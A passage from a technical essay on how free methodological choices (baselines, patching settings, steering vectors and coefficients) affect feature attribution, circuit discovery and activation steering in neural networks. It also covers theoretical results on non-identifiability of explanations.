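φ_1 = 2 · ∫₀¹ α dα = 1 and φ_2 = 1 · ∫₀¹ 2α dα = 1

With the baseline (0, 1), x2 never changes, so φ_2 = 0. The gradient with respect to x1 stays at 1, so φ_1 = 2. With the baseline (2, 0), x1 never changes, so φ_1 = 0, and φ_2 = 2.

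The output is 0 at all three baselines, which meets Sundararajan and colleagues' recommendation that the score at the baseline be close to zero. Completeness therefore requires the attributions to sum to 2, and they do for each baseline. Yet x1 and x2 get equal credit with one baseline, x1 gets all the credit with another, and x2 gets it all with the third.

Changing the path also changes the attributions. If we start from (0, 0) and raise x1 to 2 first, the output doesn't change, because x2 is still 0. Raising x2 to 1 then adds 2, so the attributions are (0, 2). The opposite order gives (2, 0). The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives (1, 1), the same as the straight line.

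Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can give different attributions for the same function. For min(x1, x2) at the point (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), Sundararajan and colleagues report that integrated gradients gives (1, 0) and the Shapley value gives (1/2, 1/2). They call preferring either result "somewhat subjective".

### What counts as an absent pixel

For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a black image, which contains no objects or other signal. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) examined that advice on Inception V4, an image classifier. The factor (x_i − x′_i) is zero wherever the photograph is black, so the black parts of a killer whale get no credit, however much the network relies on them. A baseline of any other single colour likewise gives no credit to pixels of that colour.

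In their medical example, a blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal. But if a patient had that reading and the researcher used zeros as the baseline, blood sugar would get an attribution of exactly 0.

Sturmfels and colleagues discuss several alternatives, each of which compares the photograph with something else:

| Baseline | Question | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Black or another single colour | What raised the score as the picture emerged from that colour? | Pixels of that colour get no credit |
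| Maximum distance (every value at the far end of its range) | What separates this picture from its opposite? | The baseline still contains much of the picture's information |
| Blurred copy | What did the fine detail add? | Smooth areas may get little credit |
| Copy with Gaussian noise | What separates this picture from a noisy version of itself? | Depends on the noise level; one draw can leave artifacts |
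| Uniform noise | What separates this picture from static? | One draw can leave artifacts |
| One training image | Why this score rather than that picture's? | Depends on which image the researcher draws |
| Average over many training images | Why this score rather than the usual one? | Slower to compute |

Averaging removes most of the accidents of a single draw. The method, called expected gradients, draws a baseline x′ from a distribution D and a random point α on the line to the input, many times over:

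φ_i = E[(x_i − x′_i) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i]

The attributions now sum to f(x) minus the average output over D. Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 draws for their pictures and found that the sum converged more slowly than with a single baseline. They concede that the method replaces the choice of a baseline with the choice of a distribution. In the example of x1 · x2, averaging the three baselines equally gives (1, 1). If D contains only (0, 1) and (2, 0), and (0, 1) is drawn twice as often, the result is (4/3, 2/3), which makes x1 the more important input.

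Using Gaussian noise also involves an assumption about the data, because it changes each pixel independently, while neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. Sturmfels and colleagues show that SmoothGrad times the input is almost the same calculation as expected gradients with Gaussian baselines. They suggest that SmoothGrad's heatmaps may look smooth because the method ignores correlations between neighbouring pixels.

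"Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines" did not name a best baseline. One of its tests removed the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 photographs and measured how fast the correct class's logit fell. Training images and uniform noise did better as baselines than most of the others. The blurred baseline did as well as these two when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that baselines score better when they resemble the way the test removes pixels.

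Researchers have questioned visual inspection as a way to judge attributions. In one experiment, they trained a network on images of handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner encoded the correct answer. Expected gradients highlighted the corner, which the network relied on. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, produced a more convincing picture of the digit.

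### A different baseline as a different question

The three results for x1 · x2 arguably do not conflict. With the baseline (0, 1), x2 already has its final value, so only x1 changes and it correctly receives all the credit. With (2, 0), only x2 changes, so the credit goes to x2. Sarpong and Commey take this view, and they regard dependence on the baseline as a fault only when researchers fail to state the baseline or present the attribution as the only possible one. Everyday explanations also depend on comparisons. A bank may give different reasons for refusing a loan depending on whether it compares the applicant with the average applicant or with one it barely accepted.

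This is a good reply, and it means that two heatmaps with different baselines do not refute each other. It is most convincing when the researcher chooses the question before the baseline. A doctor who asks why a patient's risk is higher than a healthy person's has a reason to use a healthy person's blood sugar as the baseline. But it is hard to think of a question about a goldfinch that requires a blur radius of 20 rather than 10. And a researcher who tries five baselines and keeps the heatmap that best outlines the bird has chosen the question based on the answer. Readers may also take the heatmap to show what influenced the network's output, without any particular comparison in mind.

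The number of steps, the number of samples and the sampling seed only affect how closely the computed attribution approximates a fixed quantity. If two seeds produce opposite rankings of two pixels, at least one ranking is wrong by the method's own definition, and more samples should resolve the disagreement. This reasoning is harder to apply to learned masks, because different seeds may lead the optimizer to different masks however long it runs.

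### From scores to a picture

A colour photograph has three values per pixel, and most attribution methods give each value its own score. To draw a single heatmap, the researcher has to combine these scores. Tětková and colleagues list four ways to do this: the mean, the maximum, the largest absolute value and the root mean square. For a pixel with scores of +3, −3 and 0, these give 0, 3, 3 and about 2.4, so the choice of method can make the pixel look irrelevant or important. The last two methods also discard the sign.

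Setting each heatmap's colour scale by its own maximum makes a photograph with weak attributions look as striking as one with strong attributions. Tětková and colleagues use one scale for a whole set of heatmaps and base it on the 99th percentile, so that a few extreme pixels do not make the rest look faint.

### Attribution to internal components

When researchers attribute an output to a transformer's internal components, these are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. The standard method is activation patching, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe as three runs of the model:

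1. The model processes a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its activations.
2. The model processes a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. The model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the stored one.

If the model now answers "Paris", that component's activation was enough to restore the answer.

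Researchers can also patch in the other direction, inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether the answer breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions test different things. Suppose two components have activations of 2 and 1 on the clean prompt and both have 0 on the corrupted one, and the output is their product. Corrupting either component in the clean run lowers the output from 2 to 0, so both look essential. Restoring either one in the corrupted run leaves the output at 0, so neither seems to matter. If the output were instead the larger of two activations, each 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted, only restoring a component would change the output.

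A researcher can replace a component's activation with its activation on another prompt, with zeros, or with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled than zeros, since an activation of zero has no special meaning. They generally prefer activations from another prompt, which tend to keep the model closer to its normal operation.

**The corrupted prompt** plays the same role as the baseline does for pixels, because patching can find only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. For "The Colosseum is in", changing the landmark to the Louvre locates the components that handle the landmark. Changing the language to Italian locates those that store the language, and may miss the factual recall. Some researchers corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that represent its key words. Zhang and Nanda advise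 against this, because the noise may push the model into states it never reaches on real text.

**The output metric.** A common choice is the logit difference, LD = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome"). Zhang and Nanda rescale the effect of a patch as

(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. Probabilities can give a different impression of the same patch. If only two answers are possible, raising the logit difference from 0 to 2 raises the probability of "Paris" from 50% to 88%. Raising it from 5 to 7 adds less than one percentage point. But the logit difference has a weakness too: a patch that simply damages the model can lower the logit for "Rome" and so appear to help. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics, and trust the logit difference most when they disagree.

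Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. Circuit researchers often want to score connections, or edges, as well, and Mahale counts 32,491 of them in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Edge attribution patching therefore estimates the effects from gradients. For an edge from component u to component v,

score(u→v) = (a_u,corrupted − a_u,clean) · ∂M/∂h_v

where a_u is the output of u, h_v is the input of v, and M is the metric. One run on each prompt and one gradient computation yield scores for all the edges. This is the gradient multiplied by the distance from a baseline, so it fails on flat stretches just as gradient times input does. For the function that levels off at 1, replacing an activation of 2 with 0 lowers the output by 1, but the estimated change is 0. Averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts reduces the problem and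 adds the number of points as a setting.

The researcher then sets a threshold for how high a component's or edge's score must be for it to belong to the circuit. Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected if its effect lies at least two standard deviations from the mean. Others keep a fixed number of edges, or enough to preserve some share of the model's performance. Heimersheim and Nanda find it more impressive to recover 80% of performance with 1% of the components than 90% with 10%, but there is no natural stopping point. *CIRCUS* (2026) records how often each edge survives across a family of settings instead of relying on one threshold.

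Mahale's grid of these choices has 18,480 specifications. It combines seven ways of scoring edges, seven replacements, four kinds of corrupted prompt, four metrics, three thresholds, two variants of the prompt and five seeds, with every option taken from a published implementation. Multiplying these numbers gives 23,520, but the grid is smaller because two of the replacements do not use a corrupted prompt.

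## Choices in activation steering

In activation steering, the researcher usually makes the vector from pairs of contrasting texts. In each of N pairs, x_i⁺ shows the behaviour of interest, such as refusing a request, and x_i⁻ does not. The vector for layer ℓ is the average difference between their activations h_ℓ:

v_ℓ = (1/N) Σ_i [h_ℓ(x_i⁺) − h_ℓ(x_i⁻)]

The researcher then adds αv_ℓ to the activations at that layer. A positive coefficient α pushes the model towards the behaviour, and a negative one pushes it away. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) proves that, of all single vectors, this difference in means comes closest to turning the negative activations into the positive ones, as measured by the average of ‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖². The proof concerns distances between activations, so it does not guarantee that the vector will change what the model writes.

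*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an IBM software toolkit, describes two well-known versions of activation steering. Activation Addition uses a single pair of contrasting prompts, keeps a separate vector for each token position and adds these vectors only while the model first reads the prompt. Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs and adds the same vector at every position after the user's prompt.

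### The catalogue

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, steered models into producing toxic, sycophantic or false text, which they used to train safety detectors. They count 14 settings in the procedure, though their own table has 15 rows:

| Stage | Setting | Their choice | Other choices in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Pairing rule | Random matching of violating and compliant examples | Two answers to one question |
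| Pairs | Number of pairs | 128 | From one to thousands |
| Pairs | Model | OLMo 2, 7B and 32B | Any model with accessible activations |
| Vector | Estimation method | Mean difference, raw and normalized; two trained predictors | Principal component, autoencoder feature, learned vector |
| Vector | Settings specific to the method | Defaults from earlier work | Tuning for each concept |
| Vector | Where to read | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
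| Vector | Which token to read | Last input token | Last response token, response average |
| Intervention | Operation | Addition | Rotation, interpolation |
| Intervention | Where to add | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
| Intervention | Layers | All, or one in a side experiment | A few |
| Intervention | Dimensions | All | A selected subset |
| Intervention | Coefficient | Ten values from 0.1 to 1.0 | Up to 80, in other units |
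| Intervention | Adjustment to each input | None | Stronger or weaker push by input |
| Intervention | Which tokens to steer | Last token at every step | Prompt only, output only, all |
| Intervention | Text generation | Temperature 1, 256 tokens, one response | Shorter texts, several samples |

Deshpande and colleagues varied four of these settings (the model, the estimation method, the layers and the coefficient) and fixed the rest. They concede that other fixed values might have changed their findings. They also searched for some of the fixed settings. For example, they tuned one of their trained predictors, a recursive feature machine that yields a direction from its gradients, over 36 combinations of settings.

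### Writing the pairs

A steering vector captures every systematic difference between the two sets of texts. As an example for formality, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a request for a professional email about quarterly performance with a request to text a friend about how the quarter went. These requests also differ in medium and audience. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) adds that differences in length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and the framing of the task can end up in the vector.

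One remedy is to put both answers into a multiple-choice question, so that the two texts differ only in the final answer letter. *AmbiSteer* (2026), which steers models towards acknowledging that a question about an image is ambiguous, compares this format with free-form responses, which can differ greatly in length and wording. The multiple-choice format can add its own artifact. In *TOPOSTEER*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) found that the differences between paired activations split into two groups according to the polarity of the answer, which is unrelated to the behaviour. For example, "yes" might be the behaviour-matching answer in 70% of pairs and "no" in the other 30%. If d is the activation for "yes" minus the activation for "no", the average contains 0.7d − 0.3d = 0.4d, so the vector also pushes the model towards saying yes. With an even split, the d terms cancel.

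When the steering vector v is the mean of the differences between paired examples, the way the researcher pairs them doesn't affect v, because the mean of the differences equals the difference between the two sets' means. The contents of the sets still matter, so if the toxic examples are mostly about politics and the harmless ones about cooking, v will partly represent politics.

The number of pairs varies widely. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 per behaviour, and Nguyen and colleagues use about 700. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measured how quickly vectors from small samples approach a reference vector from 500 pairs. Similarity generally rose with sample size, but at different rates across 36 datasets. The samples came from the same 500 pairs, so some of this convergence was inevitable. A stable vector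 can also still mix the intended concept with other differences between the paired texts. If the pairs contrast emails with text messages, for example, adding more of them would only measure the same mixture more precisely.

### Which activation to read

Every token in a text has its own activation, and the researcher must choose which to use. *Steering Awareness* (2025) uses the last token of the prompt, just before the model's answer begins. In the multiple-choice format, researchers usually use the answer letter, which is the last token of the response. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) averages over all tokens in the response. Averages vary less than single-token activations, so a direction that separates the averages cleanly may be worse at separating the individual tokens that steering acts on.

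Even neighbouring tokens can give very different results. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model towards 512 concepts. They kept the prompts and the estimation method the same and read one of four tokens from the template that ends every prompt. These are the share of concepts they steered successfully:

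| Token read | Fears | Academic experts | Moods | Average of five classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the role header | 74.5% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| The word "assistant" | 9.3% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Marker that closes the role header | 10.3% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |

A researcher who read only the closing marker might conclude that the model has almost no steerable representation of fears, while one who read the opening marker would conclude the opposite. No token is best for every class. Davarmanesh and colleagues saw a similar pattern with four other estimation methods. They propose choosing, at each layer, the token that attends most to the words that evoke the concept, which raised the average to 78.2%. Testing every combination is infeasible, since four options at each of 32 layers allow 4^32 combinations, or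 about 18 quintillion.

### Turning activations into a direction

The mean difference is the simplest estimator. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the activations, or the differences between pairs, vary most. The largest variation may come from the answer format rather than the concept. The method also does not determine the direction's sign, so the researcher has to decide which end means "more". Logistic regression finds the weights that best separate the two sets of activations, and these weights are the direction.

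A sparse autoencoder offers a ready-made dictionary of tens of thousands of directions. The researcher still has to pick one, and the dictionary may not contain the concept at all, as Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*. They favour learning the vector by gradient descent. On a benchmark that scores steered responses from 0 to 2, they list 0.322 for mean differences and 0.546 for autoencoder features in Gemma 2 9B. Learned vectors scored anywhere from 0.024 to 0.905, depending on how researchers trained and applied them. (Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.075.)

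To learn a vector, the researcher freezes the model, starts from a random v and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce a loss. Bao and colleagues tried two losses. The first falls as the vector makes the desired responses more probable. The second, a preference loss, falls as the vector makes a response with the concept more probable relative to a neutral response to the same instruction, so it needs a second set of responses. For their own vectors, the preference loss gave higher scores on all three models they tested.

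Researchers have usually fixed or sampled the coefficient during training and searched for a good value afterwards. Bao and colleagues instead learn the coefficient α together with the steering vector v. They draw each entry of the initial v from a normal distribution with variance λ/n, where n is the number of entries, and start α at β√n. The vector they add at the first step therefore has a norm of about β√(λn). With n = 2,500 and λ = 1, the norm is about 50 if β = 1 and about 400 if β = 8.

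Bao and colleagues found the results highly sensitive to these starting sizes and to the learning rates, which they chose by grid search. They therefore search before training instead of after it, though they argue that one search per layer and model can serve all later concepts. A researcher could also cap the norm of the vector during training, but they set no cap and let training determine the norm.

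The starting point can also affect which vector is learned. In an image generator trained to render text, *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) learned vectors from two starting points. They gave almost the same improvement, but their cosine similarity was 0.33 (an angle of about 71 degrees). For language models, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports low similarity between vectors from different random seeds, and between learned vectors and the plain difference.

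### Layers and tokens to steer

A researcher who steers at a single layer has to find a good one. Some test every layer, some choose the layer that best separates the two sets of activations, and others pick one from the middle third of the network. Nguyen and colleagues score layers by how widely the individual activation differences spread. A researcher who steers at three layers out of 32 has 4,960 combinations to choose from, and can either compute all three steering vectors on the unsteered model or recompute each vector after adding the one before it.

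Steering at every layer avoids the search for a single layer but changes what the coefficient means. In one comparison by Deshpande and colleagues, a coefficient of 0.7 at all layers and a coefficient of 9 at layer 6 produced text that was about equally useful for training a detector. Additions to the residual stream accumulate, which helps explain the difference in coefficients. If 30 vectors of norm 0.7 pointed the same way and the layers passed them on unchanged, their sum would have norm 21.

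The largest usable coefficient depends just as much on which tokens the researcher steers. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) set the maximum coefficient for a Llama model at 3 when steering all tokens, 5 when steering the whole prompt, and 80 when steering only the last prompt token or only the output. Bao and colleagues found that steering the first two and last two prompt tokens gave the best balance between expressing the concept and writing well.

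### Why a bare coefficient says little

The coefficient multiplies a vector whose length depends on the estimation method, and the researcher adds the product to activations whose length depends on the layer and the model. A more informative number is the relative strength, which Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, defines as

η = |α| · ‖v‖ / r

where r is the typical norm of an unsteered activation at that layer. A coefficient of 2 on a vector of norm 5 adds a vector of norm 10. That is a 50% push where activations have norm 20 and a 10% push where they have norm 100. Yet researchers conventionally report coefficients in raw units, according to *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026).

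*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a vision-language model with emotions such as fear, shows how much the scaling convention matters. Activations at the chosen layers had average norms of about 244 to 391, and the steering directions had norms of 33 to 59. With the raw direction, a coefficient of 1 adds a vector roughly a seventh as long as the average activation. If the researcher first rescales the direction to the norm of the activations, the same coefficient adds a vector as long as the average activation, far larger than any contrast in the data.

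Researchers who set steering strength relative to the activation norm still have choices to make. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the steering vector by each token's own norm, while Raj uses the average norm over many tokens. Raj also rescales the vectors for different behaviours to a common norm within each layer, whereas *Steering Awareness* deliberately keeps their original lengths.

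Steering at the same strength relative to the activation's norm can still have different effects. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scaled its coefficients by the activation norm, which was about 75 at one layer of a small model and about 188 two layers later. The steering vector was a similar fraction of the activation's norm at both layers, but steering at the later one made the text incoherent. The effect also depends on the direction of the original activation, as *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) explains. Adding a vector of norm 10 to an activation of norm 20 turns the activation by about 27 degrees and increases its norm to 22.4 if the two are perpendicular, but only increases its norm, to 30, if they point in the same direction.

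Most researchers try a range of steering coefficients and keep one, a practice that *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes as ad hoc. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), many effective settings changed the activations only modestly, and degenerate text was more common with larger changes.

### Scoring the result

The researcher must also decide what counts as success. With multiple choice, Raj compares only the two answers on offer. If z⁺ and z⁻ are their logits, the score is

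e^(z⁺) / (e^(z⁺) + e^(z⁻))

Scoring steering by the relative probability of two answers is precise and needs no judge, but it ignores everything else the model might say. Suppose steering changes the probabilities of the two answers from 45% each to 0.9% and 0.1%. The score rises from 50% to 90%, although the model now almost never gives either answer.

Testing steering on free text instead of multiple choice can lead to a different conclusion. Raj selected settings by multiple choice, then had another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rate open-ended responses from 0 to 4. The average sycophancy rating was 1.35 with a negative coefficient, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with a positive coefficient. The average hallucination rating was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction. Before the rating, Raj excluded 12 of 288 sets of responses because at least one response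 in each never ended. All 12 came from one model steered towards hallucination or away from refusal, so this reasonable rule also removed some of the worst failures.

Researchers also choose the judge that rates the outputs. Raj did not check the judge's ratings against human ratings. Deshpande and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 after a small test in which its scores correlated with those of the larger Claude Opus at 0.72 to 0.88. Both models come from Anthropic, so they may make similar errors. Deshpande and colleagues scored coherence with a separate model because a general quality score would have been lower for fluent but harmful text.

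Combining several scores can reverse a ranking. In Qwen2.5-32B, Bao and colleagues got the highest rating for expressing the concept by steering the whole prompt, which scored 1.58 out of 2, compared with 1.33 for steering four tokens. But when they combined the concept rating with ratings for fluency and for following the instruction, four tokens scored 1.16 and the whole prompt 0.88. They took the best value of each measure separately from the same grid, so the 1.58 and the 0.88 may come from different settings.

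Strong steering also damages abilities that the researcher did not mean to affect. When Bao and colleagues added vectors at every token, the same model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 97% to an average of 6.6% across 50 concepts. Raj therefore limits the loss on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. With a limit of one percentage point, the best permitted coefficient was zero in 32 of 56 cases, and with five points it was never zero. The choice of benchmarks also matters, because at a limit of three points, accuracy on school mathematics, which was not among the three benchmarks, fell by about ten points on average.

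### Control and evidence

Some researchers steer a model to control it, and others do so to show that a direction represents a concept. When the goal is control, trying many settings is ordinary engineering. A developer who wants fewer needless refusals can search through layers, tokens and coefficients and keep whatever works best, even if most other settings failed or many other vectors would have worked. The developer still needs to test the chosen setting on new prompts, because its score on the prompts used for the search will tend to be too high.

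Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that successful steering shows only that the vector v can be used to control the behaviour. The claim that the model represents refusal along v requires more evidence, because it means that the model's own computation of refusal uses that direction. The vector may instead mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model does not normally use.

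Free choices threaten this claim more because it concerns the model rather than one setting. If one combination in several hundred works, the developer has a useful tool, but the researcher has to explain why the representation appears only at that layer, token and strength. Impure pairs cause a similar problem. A "formality" vector that also makes the model write emails may suit an office assistant, but it is poor evidence of a formality direction. Very strong steering may put the model into states it never reaches on its own, where its behaviour may reveal little about how it normally works. Free choices threaten claims of absence just as much, as the fears in Davarmanesh and colleagues' experiment show.

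Steering is an intervention, so it provides evidence that correlations cannot. *Representation Without Control* (2026) notes that a researcher may be able to read a variable from a direction that has no influence on behaviour, and regards reading and steering together as a stronger test than either alone. The combined test is most convincing when the researcher finds the direction by reading the variable from it, and fixes the layer and coefficient before steering. If the researcher instead chooses them by their effect on behaviour, a change in behaviour is partly a result of that selection.

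Comparing a steering vector with other directions helps show whether its effect depends on its direction. In Raj's experiments, random directions of the same norm had almost no effect, so the steering effect is unlikely to come from the size of the push alone. Raj does not conclude that the learned directions are unique representations. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* counts a concept as real only if it passes three tests against a null comparison. Because the share of concepts that pass depends on the grid of settings, the paper relies mainly on a continuous measure of how specific the effect is. Joshi and colleagues ask for evidence that a steering vector keeps working on other kinds of data, affects little besides the concept, and combines predictably with the model's other computations.

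## Theoretical results: why a good fit does not single out one explanation

Researchers judge a heatmap by whether its scores add up correctly, a circuit by whether it reproduces the model's answers, and a steering vector by whether it changes behaviour. Even when an explanation passes its test, others may pass equally well. Statisticians use the term non-identifiability when the available observations are compatible with several explanations that contradict one another. Theorists have found versions of this problem in attribution, circuits and steering, though some of their arguments are stronger than others.

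### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates non-identifiability from three other problems that researchers tend to lump together as fragility:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies with the seed, the sample or the settings, or arises by chance among many tests | A SmoothGrad heatmap averaged over five noisy copies changes with the seed |
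| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | A researcher fits a linear model to a network that multiplies its inputs |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two different circuits both reproduce every answer |
| Mismatch | The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another | A researcher can read a concept from the activations and claims that the network computes it |

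To make these precise, the paper treats an explanation as a simple stand-in for the network, which has to answer questions about it. One such question is what the network would output if a certain neuron were zero. The researcher chooses a distribution μ over questions, a set of permitted explanations, and a measure D of how far apart two answers are. The average error of an explanation e is then

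L(e) = E_{q∼μ}[D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)]

Estimation error means the researcher has only a rough estimate of L. Misspecification means even the lowest value of L is high. Non-identifiability means several incompatible explanations share the lowest value.

Better statistics can correct estimation error and reveal misspecification. Comparison with a suitable control, such as the same network with random weights, detects much of the mismatch. Neither breaks a tie between explanations. More data lets the researcher estimate L more precisely, but this only makes it more certain that the explanations are tied. The paper therefore recommends reporting all the tied explanations instead of whichever one the method returned.

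If two random seeds produce different circuits, and both circuits fit equally well no matter how much data the researcher adds, then the seed determined which of two equally good explanations the researcher found.

### Too little information, or too many causes

*Dead Salmons* traces non-identifiability to two sources. One is underspecification, which means the observations contain too little information to single out one explanation. Suppose a café bill for two coffees and a cake comes to £10. Coffee could be £2 and cake £6, or coffee £4 and cake £2, and rereading the bill won't show which is right. The paper's main remedy is to restrict the permitted explanations. If we assume that cake costs twice as much as coffee, the only possible prices are £2.50 for coffee and £5 for cake. But the bill gives no evidence for that assumption, and if it is false, those prices are wrong. According to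 the paper, underspecification is the main problem for attribution and sparse autoencoders.

The other source is overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough to produce the effect. For example, two lamps light a room, and either is bright enough to read by. If someone switches one off, the other seems to explain the light, so the explanation depends on which lamp they switch off. Overdetermination mainly affects circuit discovery and other methods that remove components.

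The paper works through a small network of this kind, in which the input X is 0 or 1, components A and B both copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. If components outside the circuit are set to zero, a circuit containing only A, only B, or both reproduces every output. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, and no preference that treats them alike can break it because they are interchangeable.

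A different question can rule out some of these circuits. If the researcher forces A to be 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Forcing B to be 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both components remains. The paper proves that when some explanation is exactly right, adding questions can shrink the set of exactly right explanations but never enlarge it. But in a large network, the backup pathways may be active only in some contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate them.

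### One attribution, many models

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether a user can learn from an attribution how the model responds to a small change in one input. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help.

Suppose a model has a single input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. Completeness requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0), whatever happens in between. If one model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while another's rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls to 1, both give the input an attribution of 1. Yet increasing the input slightly from its actual value would raise the first model's output and lower the second's. Nor does an attribution of 0 show that the model is insensitive to the input, because its output can be the same at both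 ends and still change steeply near the actual value.

The general theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the attribution that its own function would give it. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the small range that the question concerns.
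- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave in any chosen way inside that range and consist of straight pieces outside it. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that reasonably large neural networks meet this condition.

Now take any two candidate behaviours, such as rising and falling, and any rule that chooses between them from the attribution alone. Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all rising models, that the rule recognizes them as rising. Let sensitivity be the corresponding figure for falling models. Then

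specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 50% for both, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

This result concerns the worst models in the class, which training might never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages over the simple functions ax^n − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. They proved that for some baselines the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope in 25% to 50% of cases. They also trained networks on eight standard datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image tests measured performance on single pixels, which is a harsh standard for heatmaps that people usually read by region.

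Narrower questions do have reliable answers. The plain gradient correctly separates sensitive from insensitive inputs if the change is small enough, and if the model is linear, all the methods recover its behaviour. For larger changes, the researcher can run the model on many altered inputs. Suppose a feature can change by up to 0.05, the output's slope never exceeds 1, and the output moves by 0.01 somewhere in that range. The output must then differ from its starting value over at least a fifth of the range, so ten random checks will detect the change with a probability of at least 89%. The number of runs needed rises steeply when features change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs.

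This is all consistent with the view that each baseline corresponds to a different question. Integrated gradients may answer "Why this output rather than the baseline's?" well, but the theorem shows that this answer need not reveal what a small change would do. A user who treats it as advice on raising their income has therefore made the mistake that *Dead Salmons* calls a mismatch.

### One network, many circuits

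In circuit research, conversely, several explanations can fit a single model. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then tested every circuit in the network by removing everything outside it, and found 85 that still gave the right answer every time.

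Next, they tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates and kept every labelling that agreed with the activations. The average circuit had 535.8 of these, which makes about 45,500 interpretations in all. It is easy to see how they multiply. A neuron that adds two binary inputs outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four possible combinations. If the researcher counts anything above 0.5 as "on", the neuron is an OR gate. With a cut-off of 1.5, it is an AND gate. Both labels fit all four activations. (One could object that the neuron is really an adder, and that the permitted explanations were too crude to include the right one.)

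Researchers can also start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. XOR, for example, can be computed as "at least one input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". To test a candidate algorithm, researchers replace one of its intermediate values with the value it would have on another input, make the matching change in the network and check that the outputs agree. This test is stricter than comparing outputs without these changes, but both algorithms that Méloux and colleagues tried on the XOR network passed it perfectly. The researchers found 159 minimal ways to match one or the other to the neurons.

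Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training a small network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which use the same neurons for many tasks.

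The counts overstate the disagreement, because a circuit with one idle connection added counts as a second circuit. Preferring sparse circuits would remove such near-duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity did not single out one explanation either. They acknowledge that toy networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

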